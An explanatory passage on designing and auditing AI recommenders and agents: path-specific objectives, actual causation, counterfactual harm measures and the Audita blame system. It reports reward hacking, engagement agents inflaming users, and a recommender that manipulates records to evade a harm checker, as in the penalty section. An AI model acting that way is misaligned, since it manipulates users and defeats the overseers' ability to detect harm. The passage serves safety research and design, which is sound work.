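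A participant in the same discussion suggested treating the player's knowledge the same way as the ranking, but added that the system would become less able to raise purchases as more variables were removed, and that eventually it would be simpler to choose opponents at random. He also gave an example in which the method works. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a reader who doesn't click leaves. Readers click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2.0 clicks on average, against 0.97 for five cat posts. If the score leaves out the change in the reader's opinion of pandas, the panda posts get only 0.66, so the site shows cat posts.

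Carey describes a problem with the term "side effect" that resembles the earlier one with actor-critic. If a designer draws a diagram in which the agent maximises its own estimate of the reward, no path leads through the next state of the world, so any influence on that state counts as a side effect. Such effects could still be finely tuned to earn reward, so a designer can't assume they will be as harmless as accidents.

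### What the trained agent has learned

So far, the agent has been one that does what its objective rewards, but training can also produce an agent with a different goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this happens often with policy-gradient methods, in which a reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. If someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and picking up rubbish. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't ensure that they seek reward, because it equally selects for agents that seek something that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does perfectly well. Turner advises designers to stop looking for an objective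 that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what training builds inside the agent.

This applies to the recommender that shows the inflaming article for its 0.6 clicks. Training strengthens the choice of that article, and the score is the same whether the recommender chose it because it is interesting or because it is inflammatory. If the interesting articles in training are usually inflammatory too, a recommender that has learned to look for inflammatory ones gets a nearly perfect score. Side effects during training can therefore teach the habit that the objective was meant to leave unrewarded.

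A path-specific objective can be useful even if no agent ever maximises it. When the inflaming article is worth 0.4 on its merits, ordinary training strengthens the choice of it and path-specific training doesn't. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a general way to predict how strongly training favours a motive, which is to work out which actions the motive would lead to and then use a causal graph to see how far those actions help the AI keep its influence after training. Removing mood from the score removes one way a motive to agitate people could gain an advantage.

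But such a motive can survive even if training doesn't favour it, as long as nothing selects against it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) lists three families of motives that training could favour equally: a desire for influence for its own sake, a desire for something that influence would bring, and a jumble of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says these differences can lead to radically different results in deployment, and notes that the model leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them.

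Some experimental evidence suggests that rewarding the right results isn't enough. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports that a model trained only on answers that didn't cheat still cheated more often afterwards. One possible explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning that accompanied those answers. Half of that reasoning mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. If this explanation is right, a recommender that reasons in words could learn the aim of making people angry from choices that scored well for other reasons.

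Under Anthropic's "persona selection model", an AI assistant is a character that the language model simulates, and that character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. The effect of a reward would then depend partly on what sort of character would have made the rewarded choice, which a diagram of articles, moods and clicks leaves out.

The other complication arises after training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can start optimising an objective while in use, with harmful side effects, because its outputs affect the world and the results come back as new inputs. For example, an agent asked to increase engagement on Twitter might look at its earlier tweets and make the next ones more controversial. A company could train a recommender on a path-specific score and then undo much of the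 benefit by showing it yesterday's actual click counts, which include clicks that came from anger.

### Tests before release

**A random policy provides a baseline for drift.** The test needs at least three recommenders, each starting with the same kind of users: one that chooses at random, one trained on the path-specific objective and one trained on all clicks. Drift under the random policy comes from the users and the supply of articles. Any extra drift under the path-specific recommender is a side effect of recommending well, and any further drift under the recommender trained on all clicks comes from the incentive. In the two-topic example, the random policy moved the user's interests by 0.001 and the accurate recommender moved them by 0.039, so nearly all the drift came from accuracy.

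The comparison is more informative at equal accuracy, since an agent that has learned little will have little effect. It should also run long enough to catch a reversal like the one with context swapping. Averages aren't sufficient, because the harm may fall on a small minority, as it did in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment. A low result relative to the random policy doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because random recommendations can do harm too.

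The team can check for proxies by training a separate model to predict the delicate state, here the reader's mood, from everything the objective leaves in place, such as scrolling speed or time of day. Any variable that predicts mood well might be carrying mood's influence into the score. The team can then set that variable to its default value as well and see whether the recommender's choices change. If they do, the team has to find out whether the variable is a symptom of mood, like scrolling speed, or a legitimate reason to click, like the reader's knowledge of a subject.

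The team can also train several click predictors that fit the logs equally well and compare the articles they favour. In the game with the mace, one predictor would favour the mace and another would not, and the team could use that disagreement to identify which players it needs to recruit for an experiment.

**Vary the dynamics.** In a simulator, the team can change how agitation affects clicks, leave everything else alone, and retrain the recommender each time. With the inflaming article at 0.6 and the balanced one at 0.5, the results should be:

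| Effect of agitation on clicks | Trained on all clicks | Trained on the path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 | Inflaming | Inflaming |
| None | Inflaming | Inflaming |
| Subtracts 0.3 | Balanced | Inflaming |

The two recommenders behave the same way until agitation starts to reduce clicks. The click-maximiser then changes its choice, because it responds to mood's effect on clicks. If a supposedly path-specific recommender also changes its choice, its training still gives it credit for that effect. The bottom row also shows a drawback of the method. The path-specific recommender keeps agitating readers even though they click less as a result, because its objective ignores mood's effect on clicks whether that effect is positive or negative.

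The team should also vary how easily users change. Krueger and colleagues' results held only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

To test for a learned goal, the team needs articles that separate interest from agitation, including some that are dull but infuriating. None should come from the training set, because a recommender with the wrong goal may already have learned to choose correctly among those. The team should test the system as the company will run it, with real click counts in its inputs if it will receive them in use. It should also test the whole training process, including any step that picks the best of several trained agents. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is an easy first check on that process, because a learner that is supposed to ignore the future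 should defect.

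## Checking after the event whether the agent caused the harm

Even a recommender that passes every test before release may be running when something goes wrong. In the earlier example, a reader saw the inflaming article on Tuesday and sent a stranger an abusive message an hour later. An investigator who wants to know whether the recommender harmed the stranger has to take five steps:

1. Fix the model. List the variables, the equations that connect them and the other actions the agent could have taken.
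2. Record what happened. Find the value each variable had on Tuesday, such as the reader's mood when she opened the page.
3. Name the harm. Describe the outcome precisely enough that it either happened or didn't, and say how bad it was and for whom.
4. Test for causation. Ask whether the agent's action brought that outcome about.
5. Compare with a default. Choose what the agent would otherwise have done, or how well off the person could expect to be, and work out how far the outcome falls short.

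A designer can often work from just the arrows in a causal diagram, but the investigator needs equations that are correct for this particular reader, and experiments can't fully determine those equations.

### Why "but for" is not enough

A standard legal test for the fourth step is whether the outcome would have happened but for the action. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains the test's weakness with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it plainly broke the bottle. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one sufficient cause acts before another can.

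Halpern's definition, which revises earlier versions he developed with Pearl, starts from a structural causal model with every background term fixed. An event X = x, which may combine several variables, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that φ would not have happened if X had taken some other value x′ while every variable in W kept the value it actually had.
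- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The but-for test is the special case of AC2 in which W is empty. AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

To apply the definition to the bottle, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's hasn't hit already. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

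| Situation | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still doesn't hit | No | No | No |
| Billy doesn't throw | Yes | No | Yes |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third row, W contains one variable, "Billy's rock hits", held at its actual value of "no". The bottle now survives, so Suzy's throw meets AC2 and is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the bottle still shatters without it, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

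The earlier versions also let an investigator consider values that never occurred, which could lead to false accusations. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the original version, A counts as a cause of the death, because loading the gun would have led to the prisoner's death if B had fired and C hadn't. Under the modified version, A is not a cause, because B didn't fire.

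The recommender can be in Suzy's position. Suppose a friend was going to send the reader the same article on Tuesday and didn't only because the reader had already seen it. The recommender's lawyer could truthfully argue that the reader would have been just as angry without the recommendation. But if the investigator holds "the friend sends the article" at its actual value of "no", then without the recommendation the reader stays calm and sends no abuse, so the recommendation is a cause. If the reader was already in a rage when she opened the page, and the article had no further effect on her, the recommendation is in Billy's position and the investigator should clear it.

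Two causes can also act together without either coming first. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount that would have killed the fish | What the modified definition counts as a cause |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company's dumping |
| 80 kg | Company A's dumping only |
| 50 kg | The two companies' dumping together, but neither alone |

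In the last row, each company is only "part of a cause". An investigator who reported only complete single causes would name neither company, so a practical check has to report parts of causes too. Halpern notes that in the 80-kilogram case the law would typically hold company B partly responsible as well, and he suggests handling this with a separate measure of blame.

The verdict can also depend on which variables the investigator includes. Lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, so each is only part of a cause. If the model also has variables for whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause by themselves. Halpern considers this a strength, because including those variables means somebody cares how the fire started. But a company that chooses the variables for an inquiry into its own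 product could also use that choice to shape the result.

The definition sometimes gives results that seem wrong even with a reasonable model. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. The man survives. If the poison is held fixed, he would have died without the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival, even though the assassin would not have added poison without it. To avoid this result, Halpern disregards imagined situations that are less normal than what happened, such as the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote. He says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that his is useful.

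### What the test costs

Checking AC2 for a proposed set W and alternative value x′ is easy and takes only one run of the equations. Finding a suitable W and x′ is harder, because with 20 other variables there are more than a million possible sets to hold fixed.

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single-variable event is a cause is NP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems whose positive answers can be verified quickly, and no fast general method for solving it is known. If the proposed cause may combine several variables, the problem is DP-complete. The investigator then has to find a suitable W and also show that no smaller combination would suffice, and there is in general no short proof that none would. Under earlier versions of the definition, the problem belongs to still harder classes.

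These are worst cases, and an inquiry into one incident may need only a handful of variables. Even in large models, the but-for test takes little computation because it only requires trying each alternative action. Halpern proves that every but-for cause also satisfies his definition, so an investigator can run this test first and search for a set W only if it fails.

### Two accounts of harm

An action can cause an outcome that somebody dislikes without harming them. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. His decision causes Robin to have no clubs, but few people would say that he harmed Robin. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, separate such cases from real harm by adding a default utility *d*, which is how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. Write u(o) for the person's utility in outcome *o*. An action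 *x* that leads to *o* harms the person if:

- **H1.** u(o) < d.
- **H2.** There is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing *x* rather than x′ caused *o* rather than o′.

H2 uses Halpern's definition and also requires the change in AC2 to produce o′. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default utility is the utility of having none. H1 therefore fails, and he suffers no harm. If he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They see this flexibility as an advantage because people who disagree about harm often disagree about what someone was entitled to expect.

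The main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the system allows drivers ten seconds to react and the car will crash in eight. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. If the default utility is 1, H1 holds because Bob's actual utility is only 0.5. For H2, the investigator keeps "hits the other car" at its actual value of "no" and imagines that the car had not steered into the fence. Bob would then be unhurt, so H2 also holds, and steering into the fence harmed him.

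The manufacturer would object that the alternative was a worse crash. A third condition for "strict" harm covers this:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under x′, with nothing held fixed.

If the car had not steered into the fence, Bob would have ended up with 0 instead of 0.5, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes an alert as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. To settle this dispute over the first step of the check, the investigator must decide which actions were available and what Bob could have done in eight seconds.

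Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a default action instead of a default utility. The harm done by action *a*, after it has led to outcome *y*, is

h(a, y) = E[max{0, U(ā, Y(ā)) − U(a, y)} | a, y],

where ā is the default action, Y(ā) is the outcome it would have produced and U is the person's utility. In words, the harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, given what actually happened. The "max" stops cases where the default would have been worse from cancelling cases where it would have been better. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives an expected harm for each action.

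Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. They model this with three independent traits. Half of patients are robust enough to recover by themselves, 40% resist Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
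|---|---|---|---|
| Who dies | Patients who aren't robust | Patients who aren't robust and resist the drug | Patients with the allergy |
| Share who recover | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit over no treatment | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm compared with no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). None of them is robust, so all would have died untreated and the expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but half of those are robust and would have lived without it, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, the same as the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general, so an agent that considers only expected utility will always accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit.

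A clinical trial would show the three recovery rates but not the harm. The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the allergy is as common among robust patients as among others. The expected harm would be 0 if the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it affected only robust patients. The recovery rates would be the same in all three cases.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, who introduced the default utility, recalculate the example in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They take recovery as the default and compare each treatment with both alternatives. By their account, Treatment 2 harms all the patients it kills (20%), even those who would have died of the disease, because the drug killed them first. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but would have survived Treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8, or 16%). Treatment 1 is less harmful on both accounts, but the gap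 is much smaller on this one.

### When someone else's decision comes in between

In its simplest form, counterfactual harm inherits the weakness of the but-for test. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost the clubs under the default action too, so the harm comes out as zero. Eve's decision lies on a route from Alice's action to Bob's loss, and Richens and colleagues deal with it by measuring harm along chosen routes, as with path-specific effects. They distinguish three quantities:

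- Total harm lets the default action affect every route.
- Direct harm lets it affect only the arrow from the action to the outcome.
- Indirect harm lets it affect only the route through the variable in between.

The investigator imagines that the agent had taken the default action, but keeps every arrow they exclude at its actual value. A path-specific objective does the reverse, scoring the agent's new action while forbidden routes carry their default values.

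Let Bob's utility be 1 if he still has his clubs and 0 if he doesn't.

| | Alice's direct effect on Bob | Eve's decision | Bob's utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Robs him | Doesn't rob him | 0 | |
| Total | Doesn't rob him | Robs him | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | Doesn't rob him | Doesn't rob him | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect | Robs him | Robs him | 0 | 0 |

The direct harm of 1 matches the ordinary judgment that Alice harmed Bob. It also agrees with Halpern's definition, since holding Eve's decision at its actual value has the same effect as holding "Billy's rock hits" at "no". An investigator could likewise hold fixed that the friend who nearly sent the reader the article did not send it.

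Direct harm isn't always the right measure. The recommender hurts the stranger only through the reader's decision to send abuse, so all of that harm is indirect. A company that counted only direct harm could clear its recommender of any harm its readers did to other people.

Richens and colleagues accept that neither measure suits every case, and illustrate this with two stories that have identical equations. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob and happens to prevent Eve from stealing the $2 he has. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. In both stories Bob's utility is 1. It would have been 0 if Alice had done nothing and 2 if neither Alice nor Eve had acted, so the total harm is 0 and the direct harm is 1. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second.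 Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob in order to change what Eve would do.

The explanation is reasonable, but it relies on Alice's motive, which isn't in the equations. The investigator has to make a moral judgment about which harm matters before applying the formula.

### What the two camps say against each other

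Applied to the cases so far and two others that Richens and colleagues raise, the accounts often disagree:

| Case | Harm by the actual-cause account | Total harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the fence to avoid a worse crash | Yes, but not strict | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Alice steals $1 from Bob and Eve gives him $1 | No | 0 | 1 |

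The figures for the car take "do not steer into the fence" as the default action.

In the third case, an officer is supposed to rescue a soldier from a river if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. If an investigator holds fixed the first sharpshooter's actual decision not to fire, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him. Condition H3 doesn't change this verdict, because it exempts an action only when the real alternative would have been worse, and here the soldier would have died either way. Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome, in Halpern's sense, is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

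Halpern's appeal to normality is a possible reply, because it is abnormal for the first sharpshooter to hold fire during a rescue. But it is also abnormal for Billy, whose aim is perfect, to throw at an intact bottle and miss, and the definition needs that situation to identify Suzy's throw as the cause. Anyone who gives this reply would have to explain why the second abnormal situation counts and the first doesn't.

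The fourth case is a problem for default utilities. Bob has $1, Alice steals it, and Eve replaces it out of pity. If the default is that Bob has $1, he ends up no worse than the default, so under H1 Alice did not harm him. An investigator could raise the default to $2, but Bob had no reason to expect $2. The same problem could arise if an AI agent lost a customer's money and an insurer paid it back.

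Beckers and colleagues also object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero by definition, although the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is only a point of comparison, not a statement of what the doctor ought to do, so someone asking whether the drug was harmful should compare it with no drug.

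*Quantifying Harm* argues that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so a hospital trying to minimise harm would treat nobody rather than give Treatment 2. This objection has less force against Richens and colleagues, because they weigh harm against utility instead of minimising harm alone. They also discuss a doctor who fails in a duty to give Treatment 1. The default is then Treatment 1, and by their model the expected harm of giving nothing is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

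A more damaging criticism, from Beckers and colleagues, is that modellers can tailor the result by choosing which paths count. They say there should be principles for this choice. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who study path-specific effects also have to choose paths, and that a default utility is a choice too. Both replies are true, but a company might use this freedom to avoid paying for an injury, which is worse than a scientist choosing an unhelpful path and answering the wrong question.

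The camps also disagree about which comparison is fair. The 16% figure for Treatment 1 comes from comparing each patient's outcome with the best alternative for that patient, which no doctor could have known in advance. Richens and colleagues point out that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo. They add that searching over every action and every set W is impractical when, for example, a dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding harm is DP-complete, like deciding causation, but expect most real cases to involve few enough variables for a computer to try every possibility.

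Investigators should settle the default, the available actions and the routes before an incident, when nobody yet knows whom those choices will favour.

### Building checks for AI agents

These checks are increasingly needed because one task may now pass through several AI agents before something goes wrong. Many existing tools have a language model read the log and name a single cause. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures in systems of several agents, the best such methods in the original tests named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Other tools rerun the task with one step changed. If two agents issued commands that were each enough to cause the failure, changing either one leaves the failure in place, so these tools, like the but-for test, identify neither command as a cause.

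Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system from August 2026 that builds its verdicts on Halpern's definition. It works in five stages:

1. Each agent signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. A tamper-evident record stores the messages in order.
2. After an incident, the operator defines the bad outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita collects every verified message that leads to it.
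3. A "production gate" discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, as Billy's rock never reached the bottle.
4. Audita applies the modified definition to the remaining messages and to omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required "halt".
5. It reruns the incident without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by a set amount.

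Each cause receives a degree of responsibility equal to 1 divided by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number held fixed. Two commands that were each sufficient for the outcome therefore get one half each. The final verdict lists separately which duties an agent had, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference and how bad the outcome was. One possible verdict is that an agent broke a rule but the breach made no difference.

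Audita's guarantees depend on separating causing an outcome from being at fault. A malicious agent can arrange to do damage whenever an innocent agent sends some routine message, which makes the innocent agent a but-for cause of the damage. Du and Chen prove that, even then, Audita won't find an agent culpable if its recorded conduct complied with its duties, and that it can produce a certificate identifying the agents that set up the damage. They also prove that deleting evidence makes the verdict less certain but can't get a culprit certified as innocent. A further theorem is that, when agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on recorded conduct can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm.

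The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly, with the same model weights, random seeds and simulated environment. With commercial models that don't allow this, a rerun gives only statistical evidence.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals an agent's signing key.

In the first set of tests, six agents run by the language model Qwen2.5-72B worked together on school maths problems. The agents were a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. Du and Chen introduced faults and measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from the correct one.

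| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one step at a time and rerun | 0.408 |
| Average each agent's contribution over groups of agents (Shapley values) | 0.223 |
| Audita without its rules about duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, told the correct answer to each maths problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, not told the correct answer | 0.159 |

Without the rules about duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time. Nearly all the failures involved a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator with a duty to catch it, so knowing each agent's duties mattered most. In another test, Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, which changed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. Halpern's definition can establish who made a difference, but most of the verdict depended on rules that somebody had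 to write beforehand.

The definition and the production gate mattered more in a benchmark of simulated robot accidents, whose causal structures include pre-emption, omissions and pairs of causes that are each sufficient. Audita made no errors on any of the five main structures, while the best language-model judges had an average error of 0.303. In 300 trials where the accident had no culprit, Audita never blamed anyone. The judges named someone every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer. The benchmark defines the correct answer using much the same theory of causation and duty that Audita applies, so the perfect score shows that the program computes what its designers intended, but not that a court would agree with the result.

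Other tests measured how Audita performs when its assumptions fail. When agents moved 31% of their coordination off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but didn't assign any of it to innocent agents. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language-model judges. Computing time doubled with each additional candidate cause, so a one-second limit allowed only about eight. Du and Chen haven't yet tried the system on physical robots or in a working business.

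An auditor of the two-article recommender would also have to estimate the reader's part in the causal chain, which is the most important link, because nobody can rerun a reader with the same seed and her mood never passes through a signed message. Audita also handles only outcomes that begin at a definite moment, so it could examine the abusive message on Tuesday but not a reader's slow change of opinion over a year of recommendations.

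## Choosing between design and checking, or combining them

A company can train its recommender so that agitating readers brings no reward, investigate afterwards whether the recommender harmed anyone, or do both. The two methods need different information and miss different harms.

| | Path-specific objective | Check after the event |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During training, before any harm | After a particular harm |
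| Model it needs | A diagram that includes the delicate state, and a way to estimate the score with that state at its default value | Equations that hold for the people and agents involved, and a record of what happened |
| Default it needs | An action, policy or value to fill in for the delicate state | A list of alternative actions to judge causation, and a default action or default utility to judge harm |
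| What it forbids | Earning reward through the delicate state | Nothing by itself, though a verdict can justify compensation or a penalty |
| What it misses | Side effects, harms missing from the diagram, and agents that have learned another goal | Unrecorded harms and slow harms with no definite starting point |

### Five cases

In the cases below, an investigator compares what happened with what would have happened if the recommender had shown the balanced article. Agitating a reader who would otherwise have stayed calm counts as 1 unit of harm, and so does an abusive message to a stranger.

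| Case | What a path-specific recommender does | Is the choice of article a cause, by Halpern's definition? | Harm compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means: the inflaming article leads only because it agitates readers | Shows the balanced article | Yes, if an ordinary recommender shows the inflaming one | 1 |
| Harm as a side effect: the inflaming article leads on its merits | Shows the inflaming article | Yes | 1 |
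| Two sufficient causes: a rival's feed agitates the same reader at the same moment | Depends on the baseline | Only part of a cause | 0 |
| A human decides in between: an agitated reader abuses a stranger | Gains nothing from abuse that results from agitation | Yes | 1 in total, 0 directly |
| Inaction: the recommender doesn't calm a furious reader, who then abuses a stranger | Has no reason to calm her | Yes | 0, or 1 if it had a duty to calm her |

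The check gives the same result whether the recommender agitated the reader to get clicks or as a side effect, because it doesn't measure the recommender's reason for choosing the article. Training prevents only agitation meant to get clicks. An investigator who cares about the difference, as a court might, has to look at the training objective. If that objective left out the route through mood, then by a theorem of Ward and colleagues, an agent that was optimal for it did not agitate the reader intentionally.

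Both methods can fail at once when either of two causes would be enough to produce the harm. In the earlier variant where agitation helps the inflaming article more than the balanced one, the balanced article wins only if the company's baseline assumes a calm reader. If its simulator includes the rival's feed as it runs today, the reader is agitated whatever the company does, and the inflaming article wins. When both companies build their baselines this way, each keeps showing the inflaming article because the other does. Afterwards, each can truthfully argue that the reader would have been just as angry without its article. The companies or a regulator could avoid this by agreeing on a default in which both feeds show balanced articles.

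When a human decision comes between the agent's action and the harm, the design works only if the forbidden variable lies on every route to the harm. Suppose the stranger replies to the abuse and the quarrel brings in clicks. If mood is held at its default value, the recommender gets no credit for quarrels that began with agitation. But an article that prints the stranger's phone number could prompt abuse from a calm reader, and the recommender would still get credit for the resulting clicks. The designer would have to forbid the route through the abuse as well. The check covers both cases, provided the investigator counts indirect harm.

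As an example of inaction, suppose a reader arrives furious and only a soothing article would calm her. On its merits, that article would get 0.4 clicks once she was calm, so an ordinary recommender shows her the balanced article, which gets 0.8 clicks while she is angry. The path-specific score is calculated as if she stayed furious either way, so the soothing article gets 0.7 and still loses. If it were worth 0.6 on its merits, it would win by 0.9 to 0.8, although an ordinary recommender would still avoid it. The path-specific objective therefore removes the incentive to keep her angry but doesn't add one to calm her.

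Whether the recommender harmed the stranger by doing nothing depends on what it was required to do for them. Richens and colleagues describe a case in which Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf club and doesn't. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. If harm is measured against a default utility, Alice harmed Bob, because any default high enough to make Eve's robbery a harm also applies to Alice. Richens and colleagues instead take not giving the club as Alice's default action, so she did him no harm. If she had owed him the club, the default would be to hand it over, and she would have harmed him by keeping it. A company therefore needs to write down what its recommender must do for people before anyone can check whether it failed to do it.

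### Feeding the verdict back as a penalty

A company with a working checker may be tempted to subtract points whenever the checker finds that the recommender caused harm. This adds two paths to the diagram:

article → mood → record → verdict → utility

action → record → verdict → utility

The company wants the path through mood, because it gives the recommender a reason to avoid harm. The other path exists if the recommender can affect the record in any way other than through mood. The diagram now allows an instrumental control incentive on the record, by the path criterion that Farquhar and colleagues use.

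Suppose a finding of harm reduces the recommender's reward by the equivalent of 0.5 clicks. The recommender can also ask a question that leads the reader to report that she was already angry, and then show her the inflammatory article. The question puts some readers off, reducing the reward by 0.05 clicks, but it prevents a finding of harm.

| Action | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, with the record held at its default | Penalty, with only the direct arrow to the record cut |
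|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced article | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inflaming article | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Leading question, then inflaming article | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With the penalty, the recommender's best choice is to ask the leading question. The reader is as angry as before, and the company has also lost its evidence. Similarly, the apple-collecting agents that Uesato and colleagues penalised for tampering learned to tamper in ways the detector missed.

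Cutting the path solves this only if the designer cuts the right arrow. If the score uses the record that the balanced article would have produced, the recommender gains nothing by falsifying the record. But that record shows no harm, so the penalty disappears and the inflaming article gets the highest score again. Cutting only the direct arrow from the action to the record keeps the penalty and removes the reward for tampering. To calculate this score, the designer must know what an honest record would have contained. In practice, the company can try to remove the arrow physically by having someone else collect the record through a channel the agent can't reach.

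Even with an accurate record, the recommender can still gain by moving from recorded harms to unrecorded ones, such as a slow change in opinions. It can also exploit a weak test. If the checker tests only whether the reader would have stayed calm without the article, the recommender can schedule a second inflammatory article for a moment later. The reader would then have become angry anyway, so the checker would clear the first article. Under Halpern's definition, the first article would still count as the cause, just as Suzy's throw does.

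The company can avoid the penalty by giving verdicts to people instead of to the training program. But if those people retrain the system until the verdicts stop, or keep whichever version has the fewest, their choices restore the path. The company should therefore set aside some investigations that never influence training or the choice of version, and use them to judge whether harm has really fallen.

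### Using a harm measure before acting

Richens and colleagues also propose that an agent estimate harm before it acts. Their harm-penalised utility is

V(a, y) = U(a, y) − λ h(a, y),

where U is the user's utility, *h* is the counterfactual harm of action *a* after outcome *y*, and λ is the agent's aversion to harm. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected V. It accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 from the earlier medical example scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7, although 80% of patients recover under either.

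They applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with no drug as the default, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could halve the expected harm for a 0.2% loss of benefit, or cut it by 90% for a 2% loss. These figures depend on how the model links one patient's responses to different doses, which trials can't fully determine.

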